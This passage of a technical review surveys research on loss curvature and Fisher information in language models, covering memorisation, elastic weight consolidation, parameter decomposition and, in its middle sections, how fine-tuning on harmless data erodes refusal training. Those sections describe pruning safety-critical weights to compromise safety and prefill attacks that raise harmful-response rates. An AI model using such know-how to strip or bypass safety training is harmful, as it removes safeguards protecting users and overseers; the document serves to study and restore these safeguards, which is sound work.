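where cᵢ is the curvature that example i contributes along that eigenvector and n is the number of examples. The ratio is 1 if all examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one contributes. With noise images in the training set, it fell by about a factor of ten from the top of the spectrum to the bottom, and the noise images contributed mostly at the bottom. This agrees with the theory in direction, but directions that belonged to single examples would have produced a much larger fall. With mislabelled pictures, the correct and incorrect examples contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum.

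Another of their experiments casts further doubt on the idea of private directions. They took the Fisher matrix of one noise image at a time and removed its top nine eigenvectors from the network. Accuracy over the whole set of noise images fell from 100 to 75.6 per cent on average, so the images evidently shared some of the directions used to memorise them. Such directions can still have low average curvature, because noise made up only 1 per cent of the training set. Low-curvature directions may be more accurately described as rarely used, whether by one example or by a small group.

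The pattern extends to one kind of transformer. Bernstein and colleagues trained a three-block model to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. When training included few distinct rules, the model first learned to handle new rules, then lost much of this ability as it memorised the training rules. Keeping only the high-curvature directions of the second block's feed-forward layer restored about half of the lost performance on new rules but worsened performance on the memorised ones. Doing the same to any other layer worsened both. Merullo and colleagues also had to search for suitable layers, so high curvature does not identify general structure equally well in every layer.

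To explain why such an edit can help, Bernstein and colleagues analyse a linear model. Each example has r informative features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers unrelated to the correct answer. Some training labels are wrong. In a finite training set of n examples, the barcodes correlate with the wrong labels by chance, and the fitted model uses them to reproduce those labels. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error on new examples by

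ΔR = T · d / (n − r − d − 1)

where T is the total variance of the label noise. Suppose there is one informative feature with labels of +1 or −1, and 10 per cent of the labels are flipped. Then T is 0.36. With 100 barcode features and 1,000 examples, the deletion reduces the error by about 0.04. With only 200 examples it reduces the error by about 0.37, because the model has fitted far more of the noise.

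This shows why removing memorised content can improve performance, but not why that content would have low curvature. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature along a feature is proportional to its variance. The barcodes have a variance of 1 by construction, so they have the lowest curvature only if the informative features vary more. The method fails in this model when an informative feature has a variance below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), because its direction then mixes with the barcodes and an edit cannot remove one without damaging the other. In the example with 200 training examples, this threshold is about 1.71. A useful feature could fall below it, which may be what happened to the rare facts that Merullo and colleagues' edit destroyed.

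## The case that Fisher information marks the weights a behaviour needs

An older and simpler claim is that a behaviour depends on the weights with the highest curvature on examples of that behaviour. To find the weights a chat model needs to refuse harmful requests, a researcher would collect such requests paired with refusals, estimate the Fisher matrix on them and look for the weights with the largest values.

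This claim is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' finding that recitation relies on low-curvature directions, because they measured curvature on general text, whereas this claim concerns curvature on the behaviour's own examples. The private direction in the earlier toy dataset was flat on average but very sharp on its one memorised example, so ranking directions by their curvature on that example would put it at the top. Together, the two claims suggest that a specialised behaviour should use directions that are sharp on its own data and flat on general text.

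### From pruning weights to protecting them

The idea began as a way of shrinking networks. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), LeCun, Denker and Solla wanted to delete weights from a trained network while raising its error as little as possible. Deleting a weight w means moving it by −w. If the gradient is zero and the weights do not interact, the quadratic expansion predicts that the loss will rise by

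s = ½ h w²

where h is the weight's own entry on the diagonal of the Hessian. LeCun and colleagues called this score the weight's saliency. Suppose two weights are 2 and 0.5, with curvatures of 0.1 and 4. Their scores are ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 and ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. The smaller weight matters more, so someone who pruned by size alone would delete the wrong one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) used a similar quantity to stop networks from forgetting. A network that learns task A and then trains on task B often loses its ability at A, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on task B:

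L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (β/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on A, Fᵢ is its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher computed on A's data, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β = 1 and two weights have Fisher values of 0.1 and 4, moving each by 0.5 from its value after training on A adds a penalty of 0.0125 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Training on B therefore mostly changes weights that have little effect on A.

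The two formulas measure different things. A weight that is already zero has zero saliency whatever its curvature, because deleting it changes nothing. Elastic weight consolidation might still hold that weight firmly in place, because moving it away from zero could badly hurt performance on task A. A high Fisher value therefore means that the model's predictions would change if the weight moved, even if the weight's present value contributes little to the behaviour.

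Both methods also ignore interactions between weights. Suppose a model's output is (w₁ + w₂)x and every entry of its 2 by 2 Fisher matrix is 1. Raising w₁ by 0.5 and lowering w₂ by 0.5 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 0.5 changes it. With β = 1, the diagonal penalty is 0.25 in both cases. The full quadratic form gives 0 for the first change and 0.5 for the second.

Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights in proportion to their Fisher values. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiments, it helped networks retain earlier tasks, including Atari games. This shows that Fisher values are useful for deciding which weights to protect, but the penalty would also help if high values just marked weights that every task needs.

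A researcher can also protect a behaviour without ranking the weights. The full Fisher only approximates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, so one alternative is to penalise that divergence directly. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues did this while training Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice. They used about 300 examples of good conduct to try to keep the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, and a KL penalty on those examples was one of the two most effective methods. They did not try a Fisher-weighted penalty, so the experiment doesn't show which penalty is better, but it does show that a behaviour can be protected without knowing where it is stored.

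### Loss geometry after safety training fails

Recent work applies these ideas to safety training, which teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on harmless data can undo much of this safety training. That fragility would be easier to understand if refusals depend on a few highly sensitive weights.

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that refusals are still recoverable after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and responses, changing all the weights in some runs and using LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to frozen weights, in others. They then calculated the loss on each example in several datasets before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two sets of losses. For HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful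 instructions, the correlations were between 0.85 and 0.995. For ordinary instructions, code, medical questions and reading comprehension, they ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

They also moved the weights of a Llama 3 8B model along two directions and calculated the loss at each point of a 20 by 20 grid. They then compared the pattern of curvature across the grid before and after fine-tuning. The pattern differed by 1.46 per cent for harmful instructions and 20.37 per cent for general ones. With LoRA, the differences were 12.79 and 71.98 per cent. They infer from this that fine-tuning preserves the loss geometry for harmful content and moves safety behaviour to less influential regions of the weights.

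The measurements do not locate safety behaviour in either model, so they cannot show that it moved. A grid over two directions samples very little of a space with billions of dimensions. Correlation also ignores any change that affects all examples equally. On the Llama 3 grid, the average loss fell by 0.35 on harmful instructions and 0.26 on general ones, although the fall on harmful instructions was more uniform.

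The loss on harmful content may not track refusal well either. LoRA fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1's rate of harmful responses on another benchmark from 1.4 to 25.5 per cent, yet the correlation on HEx-PHI was 0.995. Bach and colleagues would say that refusals survived in suppressed form, but a measure insensitive to refusals would give the same result.

The size of the losses is another reason for doubt. Llama 2's loss on the harmful set averaged 11.35 before fine-tuning. The averages of 1 to 4 on ordinary data suggest that these are losses per token. If so, the original model did worse than guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which would give a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The high correlation might then come from how the prompts were formatted or scored.

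Their method for restoring refusals has better support. It changes the fine-tuned weights by

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

where ∇L_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H approximates the Hessian on data whose performance they want to keep. For example, if two directions have the same harmful gradient of 1 but retained-task curvatures of 0.1 and 4, the update moves the weights by 10 along one and 0.25 along the other before rescaling. This resembles elastic weight consolidation, because the largest changes go where the retained task is least sensitive. In practice, Bach and colleagues restrict the update to the LoRA weights and add some harmful examples to the curvature estimate.

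The method cut Llama 3.1's harmful response rate from 25.5 to 3.0 per cent. Plain gradient ascent, with a comparable limit on update size, reduced it only to 24.5 per cent and lowered the score on a science benchmark from 51.8 to 30.5. Curvature evidently helped to choose a less damaging update. However, the restored model was still weaker than the original when attackers supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, producing harmful text 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 47.4 per cent for the original. Bach and colleagues accept that the approach may fail when two objectives depend heavily on the same weights.

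*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies forgetting more directly. The paper fine-tunes Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million weights, on mixtures with different proportions of narrow fine-tuning data and pre-training data. It then trains the model on pre-training data again and splits each step's effect on the fine-tuning loss into the gradient and curvature terms of the second-order expansion. The gradient term measures conflict between the two kinds of training. It is zero if the step is at right angles to the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, but the curvature term can still raise that loss. The curvature term became more important as the proportion of narrow data rose, and the loss became sharper along the direction of these steps.

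The result supports a connection between curvature and fragility, since training can erase a behaviour even when the gradients do not conflict. It does not identify the weights responsible for the behaviour, and it comes from Pythia-70M, which is about a hundredth the size of the models Bach and colleagues used. The balance between the gradient and curvature terms also depends on the size and direction of the step. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) tested seven models and found that the gradient alone predicted most of the effect of small steps. The task direction had unusually large curvature, but it was more positively curved than all 64 random directions in only four models. In some runs its curvature was negative, which a Fisher matrix cannot represent.

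### A theory of why harmless training reaches sensitive directions

If safety depends on only a few sensitive directions, harmless training should miss them. In a model with n weights, a random update is expected to have a fraction d/n of its squared length along d chosen directions. With 100 directions and three billion weights, this is about three parts in a hundred million.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that training reaches the sensitive directions because its gradient turns as the weights move. Suppose the first update is at right angles to a sensitive direction, but the gradient turns so that the weights accelerate towards it at rate γ. After a short training time t, they have moved about ½γt² along it. If the safety loss has curvature λ in that direction, the increase in loss is

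½ λ (½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8

Doubling t would therefore multiply the damage by 16. This might explain why refusals seem to fail suddenly, and why a defence that only checks the initial direction of training might not work.

The theorem assumes that γ is large enough and that the starting model matches the desired safety behaviour exactly, which is an idealisation. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ because doing so required too much computation. They instead tested whether the Fisher information on safety data has a few dominant directions, and whether an update's overlap with those directions predicts harm.

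They estimated the Fisher from the gradients of 100 safe responses, compressed with a random projection. The eigenvalues fell steeply. Some concentration was inevitable, because a matrix averaged from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. The steep fall within those 100 is more informative, but showing that it is specific to safety would require a comparison with other text.

They then fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each, where Δ is the projected change in the weights and F is the safety Fisher. This score is different from the Fisher overlap between two datasets, which a later section discusses. After full fine-tuning, the bad medical advice and risky financial advice datasets had higher overlap scores than the benign datasets. They also made Llama-3.2-3B more harmful, with harmfulness ratings of 3.65 and 3.82 on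 a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.38 to 1.77 for the benign datasets.

The agreement was weaker elsewhere. A selection of ordinary instructions known to damage safety had a score close to those of the benign datasets, yet raised Llama's rating to 3.70. Qwen3-1.7B received a rating of 3.42 after training on arithmetic problems, which Springer and colleagues count as benign, and 3.86 after training on bad medical advice. The score did not clearly predict harm when models were trained with LoRA. It also increases with the square of the update's size, so a dataset that changes the weights more will tend to score higher against any Fisher matrix, including one computed from ordinary text.

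On a rival account, the damage happens outside the sensitive safety directions. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracks the weights during harmless fine-tuning and reports a growing drift towards "danger directions", while the safety directions remain unchanged. If that is right, protecting the weights with the highest Fisher values on refusals could leave the main cause of the failure unaddressed.

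### Separating a behaviour's weights from generally important ones

The main difficulty with all this work is that a weight may matter to refusals because it matters to every kind of text. For example, changing weights that help the model form grammatical sentences would alter its refusals, along with its recipes and translations. Such weights would have high Fisher values on refusal data, but saying that they store refusal would be misleading. Goodfire associates high curvature on general text with this kind of shared computation.

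Safety training may not be unusually fragile, so fragility doesn't solve the problem. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (Poppi and Lukas, 2026) groups the erosion of safety training with other reversions, such as the return of capabilities that earlier training had removed. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) links longer pre-training to greater sensitivity to weight changes in general. A model could therefore have sharp curvature on refusals because it has sharp curvature on most behaviours.

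*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024) separated the weights critical to safety from those that matter to the model's general usefulness. Pruning the safety-critical weights, roughly 3 per cent of the total, compromised safety but left the model's other abilities largely intact. If every kind of text needed those weights, removing them would have damaged the other abilities too. The result suggests that refusals depend partly on weights of their own, but it does not suggest that a high Fisher value on refusals is enough to find them.

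With Fisher values, the usual way to make this separation is to compute them on a reference dataset as well, and look for weights that have high values on the behaviour but not on the reference. An invented example shows what this can do:

| Weight | Fisher on refusals | Fisher on ordinary text | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.1 | 40 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |

Weight A has the largest Fisher value on refusals, but it is equally important to ordinary text. Weight B is a better candidate for something specific to refusals. Weight C has the highest ratio, but moving it would hardly affect refusals, and a small error in its reference value could change the ratio enormously. Researchers therefore need to consider the size of the Fisher value as well as the ratio. Comparison with ordinary text identifies the weights specific to a behaviour, which may be only some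 of the weights the behaviour needs. Moving weight A, for example, would disrupt refusals more than moving weight B by the same amount.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, make the most developed comparison of this kind for safety. They estimated the Fisher information on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and on 100 science questions from the SciQ dataset. In the original Llama-3.1-8B chat model, the largest eigenvalue accounted for 49.1 per cent of the measured safety curvature and 27.1 per cent of the SciQ curvature. The difference was larger in the last three layers. It was smaller for the five largest eigenvalues combined, which accounted for 65.7 per cent of the safety curvature and 51.6 per cent of the SciQ curvature.

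This comparison is better evidence than the safety spectrum alone, because the model and the method are the same for both datasets. However, the datasets differ in more than safety. GPT-4o wrote all the refusals, and refusals tend to repeat a few stock phrases. Similar target texts produce similar gradients, which would concentrate the curvature in fewer directions even if the model handled refusals and science answers the same way.

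Guo and colleagues next gave the model extra refusal training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless instructions. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0 to 59.6 per cent. The largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher in the last layer's down projection rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for SciQ. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning disrupted a route in the model's late layers from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

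Guo and colleagues measured the change in SciQ curvature in a separate model that they had trained on the knowledge task, not in the one with extra refusal training. The difference between 11.2 and 1.2 could therefore be partly due to differences between the two models.

They also used the empirical Fisher, with the refusal as the label, so the result depends on how well the model predicts that refusal. In the earlier one-weight example, the empirical Fisher was (1 − p)², which increases 11.2-fold if p falls from 0.99 to about 0.967, without any change in how the model is organised. The same effect could also explain their finding that extra refusal training lowered the largest safety eigenvalues by about a factor of 100 in most layers. They took the 100 test examples from the refusal training set, so the model had probably learned to predict those refusals confidently. A rise in p from 0.90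 to 0.99 would reduce (1 − p)² by a factor of 100.

Poor fit makes the size of the increase hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern, because safety curvature kept falling in the middle layers while it rose in the late ones. Timing is also a problem for the claim that sharp curvature made refusals fragile. The aligned model had relatively flat safety curvature, and the late layers became sharper only after the training that damaged refusals, so the sharpening could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

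Guo and colleagues tried to confirm the location by copying activations between the aligned and damaged models. Replacing the damaged model's state after its last layer with the aligned model's state restored 96.9 per cent of the aligned model's preference for refusal over compliance in the first token. But only a final normalisation and the output matrix come after that layer, so copying the state there transfers nearly everything that determines the first token, wherever in the network the important difference arose.

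Their recovery experiments are more persuasive evidence that training on harmless examples left much of the refusal ability intact. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero. Even without further training, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced attack success from 59.6 to 2.12 per cent, although this prefix already begins the refusal for the model.

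The damage also sometimes extended beyond safety. In the same Llama model, accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell from 63.1 to 47.2 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost about two fifths of its advantage over chance. The damage was much more specific to safety in Qwen2.5-7B, where attack success rose from 0 to 67.5 per cent while MMLU accuracy fell only from 73.7 to 68.7 per cent.

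A more closely matched reference dataset would remove some of these ambiguities. Researchers could pair the same harmful requests with both refusals and compliant answers, and do the same for harmless requests with similar wording, to distinguish curvature associated with harmful subjects from curvature associated with refusing. They would need to measure all four combinations in one model, and either sample labels from its own predictions or correct for how well it fits each answer. Sampling creates a problem because a model that refuses reliably will seldom produce the compliant answers needed for the comparison, and its Fisher information will be small wherever it is nearly certain to refuse.

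## The case that curvature alone does not find a model's mechanisms

Merullo and colleagues, and researchers who use Fisher information to find a behaviour's weights, infer how a model is organised from second derivatives at its trained weights. Some other researchers who study the loss landscape doubt that this can identify mechanisms, meaning parts of the computation that each do one job, such as choosing the right closing bracket. One reason is that these derivatives describe the landscape only very close to one point. Another is that the methods average over a dataset, and an average does not show which parts of the weights work together.

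### Directions that change nothing

A network is degenerate if its weights can change without changing what it computes. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so its output is abx. The settings a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = ½ give the same function. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue that degeneracy hides a network's structure, because many details of the weights reflect an arbitrary choice between equivalent settings.

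The same example shows a difficulty with ranking weights by curvature. With squared error, the Gauss-Newton curvature is proportional to b² for the weight a and to a² for the weight b. They are equal when a = b = 1, but at a = 2, b = ½, the curvature of b is 16 times that of a. The feed-forward blocks that Merullo and colleagues edited allow a similar exchange. Doubling one row of the up projection and halving the matching column of the down projection changes the curvature of both but leaves the output unchanged. Weight decay makes the split less arbitrary by favouring the smallest sum of squares, which is at a = b = 1 here. Even so, a direction's eigenvalue depends partly on how the network happens to divide a computation between its layers.

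Bushnaq and colleagues describe three sources of degeneracy. One is linear dependence between activations. If two activations entering a weight matrix are always equal, raising the weights on one and lowering the weights on the other by the same amount has no effect. In a matrix with 4,096 outputs, this creates 4,096 free directions. Another source is linear dependence between the gradients passed back to a layer. It has a similar effect, although higher-order terms may mean that some of the directions are not completely free. K-FAC can detect both kinds of dependence because they produce zero eigenvalues in A or G.

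The remaining source is synchronised neurons, which switch on and off for the same inputs. Mixing the weights that enter these neurons leaves the network's output unchanged if the weights that leave them undo the mixing. K-FAC does not capture this freedom because it treats each weight matrix separately.

Bushnaq and colleagues proposed removing the first two kinds of degeneracy by rewriting each layer's activations in an "interaction basis". They calculated it by assuming, as in K-FAC, that activations are independent of gradients and that layers can be treated separately, so they do not object to second derivatives as such. They report that a variant of the basis gave sparse, modular and interpretable results in toy models but was much less useful in large language models. Removing known degeneracies is evidently not enough to reveal a large model's mechanisms.

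### Where the quadratic approximation fails

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics for degenerate models. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet explains that classical theorems, unlike singular learning theory, usually assume that different parameters give different probability distributions, and that any small change in the parameters changes the distribution. The second assumption means that the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. Neural networks violate both assumptions.

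The theory measures degeneracy with the local learning coefficient, λ. Consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly like ε^λ, so a lower λ means that the weights have more freedom. If the loss is a sum of squares, λ is half the number of squares and also half the rank of the Hessian. The two can differ for other shapes:

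| Loss as a function of two weights | Half the rank of the Hessian | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | ½ | ½ |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | ½ | ¾ |
| w₁²w₂² | 0 | ½ |

In the third row, the Hessian does not show that w₂ matters, because the second derivative of w₂⁴ is zero at the minimum. In the last row, every entry of the Hessian is zero at (0, 0). Moving either weight alone from that point leaves the loss unchanged, but moving both raises it. The loss is therefore at its minimum of zero along a cross rather than over the whole plane, and no quadratic function has minima in that shape.

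Trained networks are unlikely to sit exactly at such points, so Bushnaq and colleagues suggest measuring λ at a finite loss instead of in the limit as ε goes to zero. In one of their examples, a single weight has loss c²w² + w⁴. If c = 0.1, moving the weight from 0 to 1 raises the loss by 1.01, and the quadratic term accounts for only 0.01 of that. Neither the Hessian at 0 nor the exact learning coefficient, which is ½ here, reflects the quartic term.

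How much these higher-order terms matter in a language model is an empirical question. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied it in Pythia-1B, an openly available model with about a billion weights. They first used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit for matching brackets. They then measured the loss geometry of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 points in training. For random displacements of size r, the average increase in loss is

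r²A + r⁴B + higher-order terms

where A is half the trace of the component's Fisher matrix and B is the quartic coefficient. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so a few steep directions can dominate it.

Changes in the Fisher trace tracked changes in how much the task depended on a component, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this came from a trend across the whole model, so the trace was not good at picking out individual parts of the circuit. A different summary of the same Fisher spectrum was more specific to each component:

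q = ½ Σ kμᵢ / (1 + kμᵢ)

Here μᵢ are the eigenvalues, and k sets how steep a direction must be to count. For the 2 by 2 example in the first section, with eigenvalues of 36, 9, 4 and 1, q is about 1.59 when k = 1 and approaches 2 as k grows. As this happens, q becomes a count of constrained directions, and the steepest direction no longer dominates it. Even this count did not follow the growth of a circuit component after the component had formed.

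These results weaken the objection that curvature leaves out too much at each point. Ji and colleagues prove that λ is half the rank of the Fisher matrix when the rank of the map from weights to predictions is constant nearby. The quartic part mattered mainly for samplers that moved the weights far enough to change the model's predictions. But the test covers only one simple task, and Pythia-1B chose the correct closing bracket at just 59.5 per cent of the scored positions.

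They also found that when they moved two components together, the curvature terms linking them tracked how far the effect of ablating both differed from the sum of the effects of ablating each. K-FAC therefore leaves out some of the full Fisher matrix's information about which components work together.

### How a component responds to different data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities, which describe how a component of a model responds to a small shift in the data. For example, gradually adding more legal text to the training data changes which nearby weight settings fit the data well, and this change may affect some attention heads more than others.

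To measure the effect, the researchers sample weight settings close to the trained ones, using gradient steps with added noise and a pull back towards the starting point. For a component C, φ_C is the rise in the ordinary training loss when only C's weights move. ΔL is the loss on the shifted data minus the loss on the ordinary data. The susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ΔL)

Up to a scaling constant, the covariance χ is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as the new data's share rises from zero, so researchers can estimate this rate without retraining the model on the new mixture.

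The same formula scores a single token if the loss on that token replaces the loss on the shifted data. Suppose one sampled change to a head raises the ordinary loss by 0.1 and the loss on the token by 0.5, while another changes neither. The covariance is then 0.01 and the susceptibility is −0.01. After subtracting each head's average, Baker and colleagues take a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that it suppresses the token.

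They tested the method on a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They calculated each head's susceptibility to thousands of tokens from different kinds of text, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns. The first pattern, which mostly separated the beginnings of words from their ends, accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The second accounted for under 2 per cent in either layer, but it separated the five heads of a known induction circuit from the other eleven. An induction circuit continues repeated sequences, so if "u v" appeared earlier, it predicts v when u appears again. The same separation appeared in all four models they trained from different random starting points.

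This is good evidence that responses to data can reveal a group of heads that work together, at least in a very small model. Baker and colleagues do not expect principal component analysis alone to be enough in larger models. The method is also expensive, because each model component needs its own samples. Analysing every attention head at one checkpoint of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights cost them about $5,000.

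Susceptibilities may also be closer to curvature than they first appear. If φ_C and ΔL were exactly quadratic and the samples followed a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, their covariance would be

½ tr(HΣKΣ)

where H and K are the Hessians of φ_C and ΔL. The result would depend only on second derivatives. It would still add something to a ranking by curvature, because it compares the curvature of two datasets along the same directions.

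Any further conclusion depends on how far the sampler moves the weights, and Baker and colleagues say that the effect of its settings is poorly understood. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. When they restrained the sampler enough to preserve the predictions, its measurements reflected little except the restraint. A susceptibility estimated in a large model could therefore describe a region of weights where the model behaves differently from the original.

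### Grouping weights by the inputs that need them

Parameter decomposition starts from the objection that averaging curvature over a dataset discards information about which inputs need each component. Suppose a model needs components A and B on inputs 1 to 3, and components C and D on inputs 4 to 6. If each has a curvature of 2 when needed and 0 otherwise, all four have an average curvature of 1. These averages don't show that A is used with B rather than with C. Because the eigenvalues are equal, mixtures of the four directions are also equally valid eigenvectors, so the eigendecomposition may not recover the original components.

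The method instead learns the components. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the components should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be as simple as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a later version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

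VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

and learns a causal importance for each piece on each input. During training, it partly or wholly removes the pieces with low importance, in whatever combination does the most damage, and penalises any resulting change in the output. A separate penalty discourages marking many pieces as important. The curvature basis also consists of rank-one matrices, but they are orthogonal and come from averages. VPD's pieces can overlap, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced an earlier version, explains the connection with degeneracy: the method looks for directions that are free on some inputs, while the learning coefficient measures freedom over the whole dataset.

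A mechanism may need several pieces, perhaps in different layers. To group them, Bushnaq and colleagues count co-activation, meaning the number of token positions at which two pieces are both important. They then merge groups when doing so gives a shorter description of what the model uses. If two pieces are equally common and there are many groups, merging them pays when

α < p/(1 − p) × ½ log₂ k

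where k is the number of groups, p is the chance that one piece is important when the other is, and α is the cost of including an extra piece. With 1,024 groups, the limit is 45 if p = 0.9 and 5 if p = 0.5. The choice of α therefore affects which mechanisms the method finds.

The pieces also vary between runs. When the researchers repeated the decomposition with different random seeds, the closest matches between rank-one pieces had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28. This was up from about 0.01 before training, so the runs had something in common, but most pieces had no close match in other runs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions instead of one true set of mechanisms. If so, co-activation can show which pieces belong together within a decomposition, but not that the decomposition is the only correct one.

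### Mayner's comparison

*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* (William Mayner, 2026) compares curvature and co-activation directly. Goodfire's site hosts the report, which is not peer reviewed. Mayner registered the hypothesis and decision rule in advance, predicting that a Fisher-based measure would recover known mechanisms better than co-activation, but the prediction failed.

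The main experiment used 20 decompositions of toy networks, 15 from stochastic parameter decomposition and 5 from VPD. Mayner changed only the measure of similarity used to group the pieces of each decomposition. The correct groups were known from the networks' weights.

He scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match with the known mechanisms and about 0 for random grouping. He also calculated an AUC, the probability that a pair of pieces from the same mechanism has a higher similarity than a pair from different mechanisms. An AUC of 0.5 means the measure is no better than chance.

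| Similarity measure | Adjusted Rand index | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activation, using the importance values | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| Co-activation, counting importance above 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled control | 0.00 | 0.50 |

K-FAC was good at telling same-mechanism pairs from different-mechanism pairs but poor at forming groups. Both can be true because different-mechanism pairs can greatly outnumber same-mechanism ones. With 100 mechanisms of two pieces each, only 100 of the 19,900 possible pairs are correct. At an AUC of 0.94, an average correct pair would still rank below about 1,200 incorrect ones, so a clustering algorithm could easily group the wrong pieces together. K-FAC's index was 0.80 on the VPD networks, which implies an average of only about 0.06 on the others.

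The Fisher cosine result is limited evidence about Fisher information in general. Mayner describes this measure as "output-only geometry", meaning that it compares the effects of two pieces on the output but ignores which inputs trigger them. It can therefore fail to distinguish two mechanisms that have the same effect in different circumstances. K-FAC accounts for both the input and the output side, which may explain why it did better.

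The test also suited co-activation because it defined a mechanism by the input feature its pieces serve, even across layers, so pieces of one mechanism should be needed at the same times. Mayner also supplied the correct number of groups. When he averaged over a range of possible numbers, co-activation's lead over K-FAC fell from 0.74 to 0.29, although co-activation still won almost every comparison. Using the 0.01 cut-off in the table, which is Bushnaq and colleagues' default for grouping, gave noticeably worse results than using the continuous values.

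A second benchmark gave the opposite ranking. Mayner constructed 27 decompositions with known groups, on which Fisher cosine scored 0.36, K-FAC scored 0.31 and co-activation scored about 0. However, the learned importance values were uninformative there. The thresholded version had an AUC of 0.47, below the 0.60 Mayner had required before treating co-activation as a working baseline. The benchmark shows that curvature can carry information about groups when co-activation fails, but not that it beats co-activation when both work. In another set of constructed cases, Fisher cosine led by 0.16 on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.03 to 0.34.

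### The 67-million-parameter model

Mayner also tried the measures on Bushnaq and colleagues' language model. The original plan required choosing settings on text from some documents and testing on text from others, but the dataset did not record where documents began and ended. He therefore amended the plan and finalised it before calculating any test results.

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of this model, so Mayner measured how well it could predict text using only some of the groups. He plotted the change in its predictions (KL divergence) over a range of sizes and took the area under the curve as the score, with smaller areas being better. The area was 0.0109 larger for K-FAC than for co-activation, and 0.0113 larger for Fisher cosine. A control that ignored direction was only 0.0070 worse than co-activation, so K-FAC's directional information did not help on this measure.

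Mayner then tested the groups on two specific behaviours, closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. He switched off every group, then restored only those selected for the behaviour. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the co-activation groups restored 99.9 per cent of the lost log-probability of "her", while the K-FAC groups restored 0.1 per cent. Across all the pronoun prompts, of which there were only 16, the K-FAC groups restored 85 percentage points less than the co-activation groups. Removing the K-FAC groups also disturbed unrelated text less, as one would expect if they contributed less to the model's predictions in general.

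These results support using co-activation to group VPD's pieces, but they do not show that co-activation is a neutral standard for finding mechanisms. VPD is designed so that few pieces are needed on each input, and the main test gives higher scores to groups that let the model work with few pieces. A decomposition that started from the curvature basis might give a different result.

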